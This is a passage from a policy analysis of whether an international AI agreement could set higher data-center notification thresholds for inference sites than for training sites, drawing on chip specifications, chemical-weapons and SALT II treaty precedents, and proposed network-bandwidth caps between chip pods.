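Such a refit would also be hard to see from outside, because the building, cooling equipment and power lines would look the same in satellite images. The main evidence would be orders for switches, network cards and tens of thousands of cables. With a six-month notice period, an operator who stocked up on parts in advance could build a site below the higher inference threshold, install the network after opening, and begin training sooner than if it had reported a training site from the start. A design without fast links between pods is therefore evidence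 only of how the operator could use the site when it opens. To justify a higher threshold for longer than a few months, the agreement would need some way to detect or prevent the refit.

### Why location is a poor clue

Location is not a reliable way to tell inference sites from training sites long before construction begins. People often assume that inference sites have to be near users in cities, while training sites can go wherever land and electricity are cheap.

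Network delay gives little reason to assume that inference sites must be near their users. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a site 2,000 kilometers from a user adds 20 milliseconds to a round trip, or perhaps twice that after detours and routing equipment. A model that produces 20 tokens per second takes 25 seconds to produce a 500-token answer. The tokens arrive in a continuous stream, so the user waits for the round trip only once per request. An AI agent that makes 100 separate calls to distant software tools would lose two to four seconds in a task that may take many minutes.

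Most text inference can run almost anywhere with a good connection. Chip makers put most of their effort into reducing delays that distance doesn't cause. When Nvidia introduced its latest inference hardware, it identified the time chips take to generate each token as the new performance problem for AI agents. Distance matters more for live speech and some interactive video, and a few customers must keep their data within a certain country, so these needs affect where some inference sites go.

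Sites near cities can also be used for training. Fairwater Atlanta, in Fayetteville, Georgia, is close to a metropolitan area of several million people, and Epoch AI thinks it likely provides OpenAI with training compute. Colossus 1, in Memphis, began as a training site and later served Anthropic's customers. Two examples can't establish how often location would mislead a verifier, but they do show that an agreement shouldn't grant a higher threshold because a site is near a city, particularly when an operator can choose the location with the threshold in mind.

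### Chips sold for training or for inference

Specialized chips look like a firmer basis for different thresholds, because an operator can't change a chip's design after buying it. In April 2026 Google split its eighth generation of TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself, into a version for training, the TPU 8t, and one for inference, the TPU 8i. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give these specifications:

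| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Large-scale pre-training | Serving users, reasoning, generating samples |
| Memory per chip | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed | 6.5 TB per second | 8.6 TB per second |
| Peak rate at 4-bit precision | 12.6 quadrillion operations per second | 10.1 quadrillion operations per second |
| Chips in one pod | 9,600 | Up to 1,152, of which 1,024 active |

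Google's inference chip, the 8i, has more and faster memory than its training chip, the 8t, and 80% of the 8t's peak arithmetic rate. The chips differ more in how they connect. Google arranges the 8t in a three-dimensional grid, which suits training because each chip mostly exchanges data with its neighbors. In the 8i's network, data cross at most seven links to reach any other chip in the pod, compared with 16 in a grid of 1,024 chips. That helps with mixture-of-experts models, where any chip may need to reach any other. Google also offers a network that joins more than 134,000 8t chips.

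The 8i can still train models. "Both chips can run various workloads", writes Amin Vahdat in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, and Gupta and Mugazambi say that both systems support the whole process of developing and running a model. Google even markets the 8i for one form of training. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes it as "optimized for inference and reinforcement learning", and lists a related system, the TPU 8tx, for confidential inference and small-scale training. An agreement that counted reinforcement learning as training could hardly treat the 8i as an inference-only chip.

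A single 8i pod might be enough to break a strict agreement. Its 1,024 active chips have a combined peak rate of about 10^19 operations per second at 4-bit precision. Training usually needs higher precision, so suppose the peak rate for training is a quarter of that and utilization is 40%. The pod would then pass 10^24 FLOP in about 11 days without any connection to other pods. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take it about three years, so an operator planning a run of that size would have to join many pods together, which would require the same network refit as at any other inference site.

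Product names are an even weaker guide to whether a chip is used for training or inference. Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025) introduced Amazon's Trainium3 as a training chip, yet Anthropic's software distributes its work across several chip families, including Trainium. The chipmaker Cerebras sold its machines mainly for training before it launched an inference service on them in 2024.

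Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU comes closest to a chip that only does inference. According to Techzine's *Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026*, Nvidia licensed the technology from the startup Groq in a $20 billion deal and presented the chip about three months later, although Groq had probably done most of the development before the deal. The memory is on the chip itself and extremely fast, which speeds up token generation, but each chip has only 500 megabytes, according to the technology news site Noqta. An H100 has 160 times as much. A rack of 256 Groq chips has 128 gigabytes, so the 1.6 terabytes needed to train a 100-billion-weight model would take up 13 racks, not counting intermediate results.

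But Nvidia pairs these racks with racks of its Rubin chips, and the two types jointly compute every layer of a model as it generates text. Nvidia describes the Rubin racks as flexible and general-purpose, so a site with Groq hardware will normally also contain chips that can train. It would make sense to count the Rubin chips in full toward a notification threshold and to consider a discount only for the Groq chips. The parties would also have to track changes in the chips on the market. Nvidia had planned another specialized inference chip, the Rubin CPX, but ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, reports that the company has all but dropped it in favor of the Groq chips.

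Scher and Thiergart write that chip makers already try to build chips that excel at training or at inference, but rarely make a chip deliberately bad at the other task. An agreement would need chips that "cannot practically" train, which is much harder to achieve. They estimate that developing and testing such chips would take at least two years, with more time needed for mass production. Google's experience fits that estimate, since Vahdat says the company anticipated the demand for inference behind its two designs several years ahead. Ansari cites an estimate that a different governance feature, a meter inside the chip that counts operations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be present in enough chips.

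Scher and Thiergart also think that preventing a capable state from training on inference-only chips "may prove extremely difficult or effectively impossible". Some current inference chips are probably difficult to train on because they lack operations that the backward pass requires. A determined state could send those operations to other chips or find an approximation that works well enough, and researchers might develop new training methods for the restricted chips. A site with both Groq and Rubin hardware would already have the other chips. Scher and Thiergart see more promise in using inference-only chips for domestic regulation, because companies have fewer resources than states and their employees are more likely to report violations.

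Even a successful design would leave the existing chips in place, most of them general-purpose. A state could secretly train on its older chips while declaring the new ones for inference.

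## Declared intended use as a legal test

Since most AI chips can both train and run models, the parties might ask each operator what a planned site is for. An operator can answer before it has ordered any chips, when there is nothing yet to measure. The answer has legal uses, but it gives other states little protection against a quick change of plan.

### What a declaration can do

When a state declares to the other parties that a site is for inference, it commits to that use. Training a model there breaks the commitment, and the other parties can then demand an explanation without first proving that the training was dangerous.

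How easily the other parties to an agreement can prove a breach depends on the wording. Suppose an operator declares in January that it "intends" to use a site for inference, and starts training there in September. The declaration was false only if the operator already planned the training in January, and the evidence for that would be in its internal emails. If the state had promised instead that nobody would train models at the site, the other parties would only have to show that training took place. Drafters should therefore ask for a promise about conduct rather than a statement of intention.

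Inspectors can also use a declaration as a baseline. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the global ban on those weapons, governments declare certain ordinary chemical plants and inspectors visit some of them. The general aim of these visits is to check that a plant's activities match its declaration, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. A training run at a data center declared for inference would be a breach that inspectors could identify, while the same run might break no rule at a site with no declaration.

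### What a declaration cannot do

An operator's declaration of intended use is not evidence of what a site can do. Two sites with the same chips and network can train the same model equally fast, even if their operators declare different uses.

A statement of intention also does not bind whoever runs the site next. Colossus 1, for example, passed from xAI to Anthropic in 2026. The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced a similar problem with ownership. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* says they could not agree whether a state "controls" a chemical agent that a company it partly owns develops in another country. They therefore made each state responsible for everything in places under its jurisdiction or control, whoever owns it. An AI agreement could likewise make the host state answerable for every data center on its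 territory, and the state could apply the restriction to new tenants through its own laws.

A later government is harder to hold to a promise, because a treaty binds it only until it withdraws. SALT II, the US-Soviet nuclear arms treaty, allowed either side to leave on six months' notice (*Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, 1979, text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists). Under a similar clause, a government could give notice, spend the six months preparing its inference sites for training, and start training once the treaty no longer applied.

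A single label also works badly for sites that do both training and inference. An operator that serves users by day and trains models overnight, as DeepSeek has done, would have to announce two changes of use every 24 hours. If the parties instead counted any site that does some training as a training site, companies that want to move chips freely between jobs would have little reason to choose the inference label, unless they planned to train there anyway.

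### An American rule about training

US export law contains a recent example of a test based on use. On May 13, 2025, BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* warned companies that they may need a license to supply advanced chips to foreign data centers. The warning applied if a company knew that the data center would use the chips to train AI models for customers headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

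BIS defined training as feeding large quantities of data into a model while algorithms evaluate and improve its output. The definition clearly covers pre-training, but it is less clear whether it covers reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of the data itself.

The statement also applied to chips that an operator already had. In export law, a "transfer" can mean a change of use or user within the same country. An operator could therefore need a license to switch chips from inference to training for one of these customers, even if the chips stayed in their racks.

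The test depends on what the company knows. BIS forbids companies to "self-blind", or deliberately avoid finding out, and publishes warning signs to look for. But a supplier that made proper checks and was still deceived by its customer would have a good defense. This standard may be acceptable for a law about private suppliers, but it would be weak for a treaty, because the declaring state also controls most of the evidence about whether its declaration is true.

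The statement's current status is unclear. Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security released Policy Statement clarifying export controls* (2025) lists it as adopted, but a much broader BIS control, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. In its summary of the new rule, BIS formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule but does not mention the 2025 statement.

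The new control no longer depends on training. BIS describes its target as computing power for "training or running" advanced models. Exporters need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center that provides a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in the embargoed countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation:

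H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100-equivalents, at one data center or across several linked ones.

The new rule also contains a change-of-use duty. If a data center starts serving these customers above the threshold after it has received its chips, someone must obtain a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. But the duty depends on who the customers are, so an operator that switched between inference and training for the same customers would not trigger it.

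### The case for relying on purpose

BIS did keep one exemption based on purpose. Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to decide what to show people, do not count toward the license requirement. BIS's reason is that they "do not pose the same national security threat".

A supporter of purpose-based notification thresholds could build a good case on this reasoning, though BIS was writing about exports. The harm a data center can do depends on how people use it, and the same chips can rank holiday videos or train a model that helps design weapons. A rule that ignores this difference makes companies report harmless sites and officials read those reports. The operator usually knows the site's purpose early, because it needs a business plan to borrow the money for construction.

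Declaring a site's purpose also reveals much less than technical monitoring would. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that every additional measure of assurance may expose something of strategic value. A monitor who examines a state's chips, their connections and their network traffic could learn how quickly the state can mobilize computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Daley also considers it defensible to monitor training compute in the near term, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination and can leave evidence before the model is finished. If a large violation would probably come to light anyway, the parties might accept declarations that they can't fully check in advance.

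The argument for using declared purpose as a legal test is strong in domestic regulation, because a company that lies to its regulator risks prosecution and the loss of its chip supply, and any of its employees could report it. The argument is weaker between states. A government that has ordered or approved a false declaration won't prosecute the company that made it, and other states can't search the company's offices.

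The recommender exemption also covers an activity that BIS considers low-risk in itself, whereas it lists both training advanced models and running inference on them as threats.

### A change-of-use clause against the clock

Drafters who wanted a higher threshold for inference sites would probably also require operators to report converting a site to training. Suppose an agreement requires six months' notice of training sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents and of inference sites above 50,000. It also requires six months' notice before anyone uses an inference site above 10,000 for training. An operator builds an inference site of 49,000 H100-equivalents, which it does not have to report, and later decides to train there.

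An honest operator announces the change, waits six months and then starts. The other parties get their full warning, however fast the operator could have converted the site. But during those six months, only the operator's promise may be preventing the training. If the operator breaks that promise and announces nothing, the other parties have to discover the conversion themselves:

warning = conversion time − time taken to discover it

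Even if they discover it on the first day, they get six months' warning only if the conversion takes at least six months.

A site with general-purpose chips and a fast network fails this test badly. If the switch takes three days, including time to load the data and test the software, the other parties get at most three days' warning. By the end of the six months that the operator should have waited, the site could have performed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization. Daley writes that a monitoring system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

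The clause works better if the operator has to install a network first. Suppose installation takes four months, and the other parties find out after one month from orders for switches and cables. They get three months' warning, half of what the agreement promised. If they find out only when training starts, they get none.

For a slow refit, drafters could require notice when the operator orders the equipment, which would add the delivery time to the warning. They could also shorten the notice period for conversions to two months, so that the other parties would have two months to discover a four-month refit and still get the promised warning. Neither change helps with the three-day switch, which requires no new equipment. A notice period short enough to match it would leave other governments no time to respond.

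The higher threshold also makes discovery harder. Because the operator never had to report the site of 49,000 H100-equivalents, other states might not know where it is, who runs it or what its network looks like. They would have no reason to watch it for deliveries of switches.

### How the chemical treaty lists ordinary plants

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to decide how to treat factories that could make dangerous chemicals but did not. Some countries wanted routine inspections of all plants that could make chemicals for weapons. Others worried about the effect on their chemical industries and doubted that governments could identify all the plants. The compromise required governments to declare the most significant plants and delayed routine inspections until the fourth year after the treaty came into force.

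Two thresholds determine which sites governments must list. Both concern organic chemicals that are not on the treaty's schedules of controlled substances:

| What the site made in the previous calendar year | Listed above |
|---|---|
| Unscheduled organic chemicals, all plants on the site combined | 200 tonnes |
| One such chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, at a single plant | 30 tonnes |

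The threshold is lower for phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine because these elements occur in chemical weapons. The treaty is thus a precedent for setting different thresholds according to risk. The OPCW, which carries out the inspections, says it inspects these ordinary plants because someone could convert them to make weapons. The plants made up about 85% of the nearly 5,000 chemical sites open to inspection worldwide, according to the OPCW's undated announcement of its 1,000th such inspection.

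Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments do not have to list sites that "exclusively produced explosives or hydrocarbons". The analysis on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site explains that the drafters left out these sites, such as petrochemical plants and factories for conventional munitions and rocket fuel, because they are unlikely to be suitable for chemical weapons work. The exemption depends on what a site has actually made, and a site loses it by making anything else. It is therefore not a precedent for a higher inference threshold based on declared purpose.

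Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. A state could not justify a warehouse full of nerve agent by calling it a research supply. Under a similar rule, a data center declared as an inference site would be treated as one only if its number of chips and network design were consistent with inference.

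The treaty also separates listing from inspection, which suggests a way to keep sites like the one with 49,000 H100-equivalents from going unreported. A site whose only product is 100 tonnes a year of a fluorine compound goes on the list, but routine inspections start only above 200 tonnes. An AI agreement could similarly require a short notice for every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents, and reserve detailed reports and inspections for training sites and for inference sites above 50,000. Other states would then know about the smaller inference sites before anyone converted them to training. Governments report chemical output in broad bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, and could report chip numbers the same way to protect commercial secrets.

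The comparison with chemical plants is limited because governments list those plants by the previous year's output, which a planned data center doesn't have. A hydrocarbon plant's equipment also restricts what it can make in the coming year, while an inference site with general-purpose chips can start training within a week. Inspectors can test samples from a chemical plant for banned substances, but a training run produces a file that the operator can encrypt or move to another country before they arrive.

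In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write that sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, while one cluster of AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. The ordinary plants on the chemical list are closer to data centers because they too have legitimate uses. The paper also argues that the chemical treaty's procedures from 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of six to 24 months. That difference weakens the comparison with ordinary plants as well. If an AI agreement exempted certain designs as unsuitable for training, the parties would have to keep reviewing the list of exempt designs.

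### How SALT II told airplanes apart

SALT II relied on physical differences to determine which airplanes counted as heavy bombers. The treaty limited each side to a total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers, heavy bombers and certain air-launched missiles. The two governments had trouble agreeing which airplanes to count because some were the same type as a bomber but did other jobs, such as refueling.

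Every airplane of a heavy-bomber type counted unless it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it could not carry out a heavy bomber's mission. The other side also had to be able to verify those differences by national technical means, such as satellites. Painting a tanker a different color would not have been enough, because it might still have carried bombs. The lack of a working bomb bay would have been better evidence.

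The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers and agreed to give them such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. Neither side ratified SALT II, so it never formally entered into force, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation records that both honored its terms until 1986. An AI agreement could set a similar deadline for existing data centers whose operators want them to count as inference sites.

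The parties did not use the physical test for every airplane. They exempted the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine airplane, by name and in its existing configuration, and said this set no precedent. For the Backfire, a Soviet medium-range bomber, the United States accepted a statement of intention. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, saying that his country "does not intend" to give the Backfire intercontinental range. The statements reproduced by FAS (1979) show that President Carter entered the treaty on the basis of the Soviet commitments about the airplane, and that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, confirmed a production limit of 30 a year. Rival states have therefore relied on declared intentions in a serious arms agreement, but in this case they also set a production limit, which reduced the damage if the intention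 changed.

For data centers, the SALT II approach would reverse the burden of proof. Every large site with general-purpose chips would count as a training site unless its design showed that it could not support a large training run. The most promising physical evidence would be the absence of fast links between pods.

However, a satellite can photograph an airplane on a runway but not the network inside a building. SALT II allowed the parties to agree on cooperative measures to make satellite monitoring more effective, but for a data center, inspectors would have to check the cables and switches on site and return to make sure that nobody had added more. Also, an airplane without a bomb bay can't do a bomber's job, while slow links between pods may only make training slower. The parties would have to decide how slow the links must be, which would require knowing how much data training and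 inference each send between pods.

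## Network traffic as a sign of training capacity

The parties need to know how much data training and inference send between pods before they can decide how slow the links between pods must be. In the simplest case, training a large language model sends more than a million times as much data across those links as running it does. But the gap narrows sharply when operators spread inference over many servers or developers train with less communication.

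### Gradients and tokens

Scher and Thiergart calculate the gap for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. Meta did most of the pre-training in groups of 128 H100s, with a full copy of the model in each group, so they treat such a group as a pod. At two bytes per number, the gradient comes to about 812 gigabytes. They assume that each pod sends its gradient and receives the average once per training step, and that a step takes 6.2 seconds:

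812 GB ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB per second in each direction

For inference they start from Meta's figures for 16 chips, which together read about 5,000 tokens of users' prompts per second. At the same speed per chip, a pod of 128 would read 40,000. The model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them, and a byte is eight bits:

40,000 × 17 ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes, or 85 KB, per second

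Gradients therefore need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as tokens.

Most of the assumptions about inference make the gap look smaller than it is. The calculation assumes the pod only reads prompts, but generating answers is slower and would produce only about 17 KB per second. It also assumes the tokens are uncompressed, though software could probably shrink them to less than one bit each. The weakest assumption is the scaling from 16 chips to 128, because a larger pod may process more tokens per chip. Scher and Thiergart call this scaling a major source of error. Even if the inference figure were 100 times too low, gradients would still need about 15,000 times as much bandwidth as inference.

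### From the gap to a cap

A network cap uses this gap by setting a verified upper limit on the data rate between pods, high enough for tokens but too low for gradients. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues proposed an early version called "Fixed Set", in which a manufacturer would build a small group of chips that communicate quickly with each other but not with other chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds a looser variant with an adjustable limit on the number of connected chips or the bandwidth between them. The limit could depend on what the operator is permitted to do. Scher and Thiergart would put the limit in the networking equipment so that it also works for chips already in use.

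They set their example cap far below 131 GB per second because developers can train with less communication. They suppose a developer compresses the gradients 100-fold and exchanges them only once every 100 steps. Each pod would then send 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB per second. They base both reductions on published experiments with much smaller models or with fine-tuning, and describe the combined figure as rough.

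They suggest a cap of 125 KB per second (1 megabit per second) to make even this kind of training about 100 times slower. A 90-day run would then take more than 25 years.

| Traffic across the boundary of a 128-chip pod | Rate in each direction |
|---|---|
| Gradients in ordinary training | 131 GB per second |
| Gradients in low-communication training | 13.1 MB per second |
| Illustrative network cap | 125 KB per second |
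| Tokens, while reading prompts | 85 KB per second |
| Tokens, while generating answers | 17 KB per second |

A developer could also avoid sending full gradients by giving each pod a few of the model's layers. Each pod would pass its intermediate results for each token to the next pod. For Llama, that means sending 16,384 numbers per token instead of the token itself, which takes only 17 bits. Meta's run processed about 2.6 million tokens per second, but Scher and Thiergart estimate that a model designed for this method could process about 12 per second under the cap, or 1,250 if the developer managed to compress the traffic 100-fold.

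A cap of 1 Mb/s is far below the speed of a network that engineers would normally call slow. Standard Ethernet cables carry at least 1,000 Mb/s, or 125 MB per second, nearly ten times what low-communication training needs in this example, and many servers have faster connections. Suppose a pod has 16 servers, each with one 100-gigabit Ethernet link to the rest of the site. Together the links carry 200 GB per second, so the gradient would cross in about four seconds. If the chips sat idle during the transfer, a step would take about ten seconds instead of six, and the training run would take roughly two-thirds longer. Congestion would add to the delay, but a state that badly wanted the model might accept it. A site design should therefore not qualify for a higher threshold merely because it uses Ethernet instead of a specialized AI network.

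The cap also has no effect on training inside a pod. At 40% utilization, 128 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP, the lowest proposed limit on a training run, in about seven and a half months without exchanging any data with other pods. One of Google's 9,600-chip TPU 8t pods could pass 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months, using the same rough allowance for precision as in the earlier TPU 8i example. An agreement that limits bandwidth between pods must therefore also limit pod size.

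### A test on four chips

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea on two servers from Microsoft's cloud, each with two Nvidia A100s (the generation before the H100), connected by 100-gigabit Ethernet. A small program on each server recorded how much data passed between the two.

They first fine-tuned two small language models, one of them a mixture of experts, across both servers. Traffic averaged 2 to 3 GB per second. When they ran a text model for inference, traffic averaged around 10 KB per second, with short peaks as requests arrived.

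A picture contains far more data than a sentence, and Scher and Thiergart had worried that a cap might make it impractical to generate images and video. In the experiment, a model that produced one large image every two seconds caused peaks of about 700 KB per second. Five-second video clips caused less traffic because each one took the chips so long to compute. Both stayed below the limit of 1 MB per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose. That limit is eight times the 1 Mb/s in Scher and Thiergart's example (a megabyte is eight megabits), and the image model would have exceeded the lower limit.

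They also tried to evade their own monitor. They trained an 8-billion-weight model with DiLoCo, a method in which each of two servers trains by itself for 500 steps before they exchange results. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the run because the exchanges came in bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second, thousands of times the level of text inference.

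The monitor detected this run, but a hard cap might have slowed it by less than the factor of 100 that Scher and Thiergart aim for. At 1 MB per second, 100 gigabytes takes about 28 hours to transfer. The ordinary run moved its 10 terabytes in roughly an hour and a half, at about 2 GB per second. These round figures suggest a slowdown by a factor of about 20. That would deter most companies, but perhaps not a government with plenty of chips and no deadline.

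Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their prototype "trivially spoofable" because the operator controls both the monitoring software and the hardware it runs on. The program took a reading only every 15 seconds, so an operator could fit short bursts of traffic between readings until the total passed 2 gigabytes in an hour and set off a second alarm. They did not test reinforcement learning or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of weights and so produces small gradients.

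Traffic is also hard to monitor on a working cluster. In *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster used to develop language models, the switches reported traffic every 60 seconds, which smoothed out bursts lasting less than a second. The counters also combined all the traffic in a pod, so the researchers couldn't tell which job had produced it. A physical cap avoids both problems because a link that can't carry more than 1 MB per second limits all traffic, even between readings, and nobody has to interpret the data.

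The most serious limitation for setting thresholds is that the models were small. Each fit on one or two chips, so servers did not have to share the work of running one during inference. Commercial operators often spread a single model over dozens or hundreds of chips.

### When inference needs a fast network

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek served its V3 model on a cluster of H800 chips, all connected to one another through InfiniBand, a fast type of network common in supercomputers. The company used separate groups of chips to read prompts and to generate answers. The smallest group for reading prompts had four servers and 32 chips, and the smallest for generating answers had 40 servers and 320 chips.

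DeepSeek needed such large groups because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and the company placed only one expert on each chip during generation. The chips therefore had to exchange data in nearly every layer. While the model processed prompts, DeepSeek moved this data between servers by the same method it used in training.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper from the company, shows how much the speed of the network matters. With links of 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s), the exchanges take about 242 microseconds per layer. V3 has 61 layers:

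61 × 242 microseconds ≈ 14.8 milliseconds per token

The network alone limits the model to about 68 tokens per second for each user. If each chip had a link of only 1 Mb/s, generating a single token would take more than an hour and a half.

Companies besides DeepSeek, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, spread experts widely in their serving systems, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. A fast network between servers therefore doesn't prove that an operator intends to train.

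The separation of reading and generation creates even more traffic. The chips that read a prompt store intermediate results for it, known as the KV cache, and must send the whole cache to the chips that will write the answer. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measures how fast different models produce this data. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, a server with eight H200s running MiniMax-M2.5 produced about 60 Gb/s. In a pod of 128 such chips, the 16 servers would together produce:

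16 × 60 Gb/s = 960 Gb/s, or 120 GB per second

That is almost the same as the 131 GB per second of gradients in the Llama example. The match is partly luck, since the models and chips differ, but it shows that the millionfold gap disappears when an operator reads prompts in one pod and writes answers in another. The remaining difference is that the cache travels in one direction, while pods both send and receive gradients.

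*An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) analyzes a week of records of ordinary commercial traffic from one application at the Chinese company Alibaba. In the median hour, moving the KV cache took 1.10 times as long as processing the prompts.

Newer models produce much smaller caches. Ring-2.5-1T, a trillion-weight model, produced about 2.6 Gb/s of cache data per server at the same prompt length. For 128 chips, that is still around 5 GB/s, or 40,000 times Scher and Thiergart's cap.

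An operator can comply with a cap by doing both phases inside one pod, but under a strict cap it would give up the efficiency gained by splitting them between clusters. In a case study with one of Moonshot's own models, sending long prompts to a separate cluster of faster chips raised throughput by 54%, or about 15% for the same money.

It would also have to fit the model into the pod. DeepSeek's group of 320 chips is two and a half times the size of Scher and Thiergart's pod. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that the company later reduced the group for generation to 144 chips, which is still too large for the pod. Chips with more memory make smaller pods practical, and even very large models need far fewer chips for inference than for training. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a handful of racks could run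 eight copies of a trillion-weight model, and uses 8,000 racks in its example of training one.

### How high a workable cap would be

Scher and Thiergart's figure of 1 Mb/s is probably too low for current inference hardware. Their 5,000 tokens per second for 16 chips is about 310 per chip, whereas Sarbakysh and Moskvin use 10,000 per chip as the upper end for DeepSeek-R1 on recent hardware. At that rate and two bytes per token, a pod of 72 chips would need 1.4 MB per second. This exceeds the limit they chose in their own experiment, although they say a verifier and an operator could negotiate a different one.

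The format of the data can affect outgoing traffic more than the number of tokens does. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, nacicankaya shows that an ordinary web service wraps each token in labels and other text, so a single word can take up about 250 bytes. In that format, a group of 256 chips serving a DeepSeek model would generate around 385,000 tokens per second and send out 96 MB per second. At two bytes per token, the same output would take less than 1 MB per second. An operator could therefore stay under a strict cap on outgoing traffic by sending bare tokens from the group and adding the wrapping on an ordinary server outside it.

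The alternative is a looser cap combined with other restrictions. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (2026) proposes 1 Gb/s for a rack of 72 chips, which is 1,000 times Scher and Thiergart's figure. The company estimated the traffic for the most demanding case it considered, a busy pod that receives mostly images, and at least doubled it. Operators would hardly notice such a cap. But 1 Gb/s is 125 MB per second, well above the 13.1 MB per second that Scher and Thiergart think low-communication training might need.

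Lucid Computing would therefore limit memory as well, giving each pod just enough to serve a leading model, which it assumes has about six trillion weights. Training a model ten times larger would take the memory of 36 to 71 pods, so the pods would have to exchange data constantly over the slow links. A router would also send each request to a random pod, so that an operator couldn't direct intermediate results from one chosen pod to the next.

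The company estimates that such a training run would need at least 350 times as many chips, or take at least 350 times as long. It has not built the system yet, and it had an AI model produce the analysis behind the estimate. Lucid Computing concedes that the design gives weaker assurance against training models smaller than the current leaders. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would fit into a single pod even with all the extra data that training requires. The parties would need a stricter cap to restrict models of that size.

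The design also places a heavy burden on operators. Pods could only answer requests, so if an AI agent needed to search the web or run a program, a server outside the pod would have to do it and send back the result. Engineers could no longer fine-tune models or test new software on those chips. This would be expensive for companies that move chips between research and serving customers every day.

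### Loading a model and lifting the cap

A strict cap on network traffic blocks loading the model, which every inference site must do. At 125 KB per second, copying Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days. Loading a model exceeded the limit even in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's small experiment.

Scher and Thiergart propose networking equipment with a physical switch. In one position the link carries 1 Mb/s, and in the other 400 Gb/s, which is enough to load the model in about 16 seconds. Inspectors and cameras would check the position of the switch, and the operator could use the fast setting perhaps once every 48 hours.

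Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest alternatives. A verifier could count the total data over a longer period, or allow infrequent bursts. The operator could also copy the model to a server that the verifier trusts, where someone would check that the file was permitted before it went on to the pod. Since loading a model moves data only into the pod, the verifier could keep the outgoing link slow the whole time.

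An operator would gain little by exchanging gradients during these short openings. At 6.2 seconds per step, each pod would train alone for about 28,000 steps between openings, compared with 500 in the DiLoCo experiment. Reinforcement learning is a greater worry because pods that only generate attempts at a task can work under the cap and receive the updated model every two days. Scher and Thiergart warn of a similar problem with synthetic data, because if most of the computation in training goes into producing examples, a cap leaves most of it unaffected.

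The switch also creates a problem for advance notice. A site whose links can carry 400 Gb/s already has a network fast enough for training, and only the verified position of the switches keeps the operator from using it. A government that expelled the inspectors and turned the switches could start a large training run almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that such a cap would be very easy to undo if national priorities changed, and compare this to the US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. They also see an advantage in this, because the parties could lift the caps if they later agreed that large training runs were safe.

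A site built without fast links between pods takes longer to convert, but models also take longer to load there, and the network must be very slow to hinder training. A Fixed Set would be the hardest to reverse because the limit is built into the chips, but it wouldn't affect the millions of chips already installed.

Inspectors would also have to make sure that data could not leave a pod by other routes. A hidden radio link at 500 Mb/s, about the speed of a 5G phone, would be 500 times faster than the cap, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Data might leave more easily through ordinary storage equipment. DeepSeek's file system can supply a server with more than 40 GB per second of cached inference results. At that rate per server, a pod of 16 servers could read an 812 GB gradient from shared storage in less than two seconds. A cap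 must therefore cover the storage network as well as the links made for the chips.

### What plans, orders and cables can show

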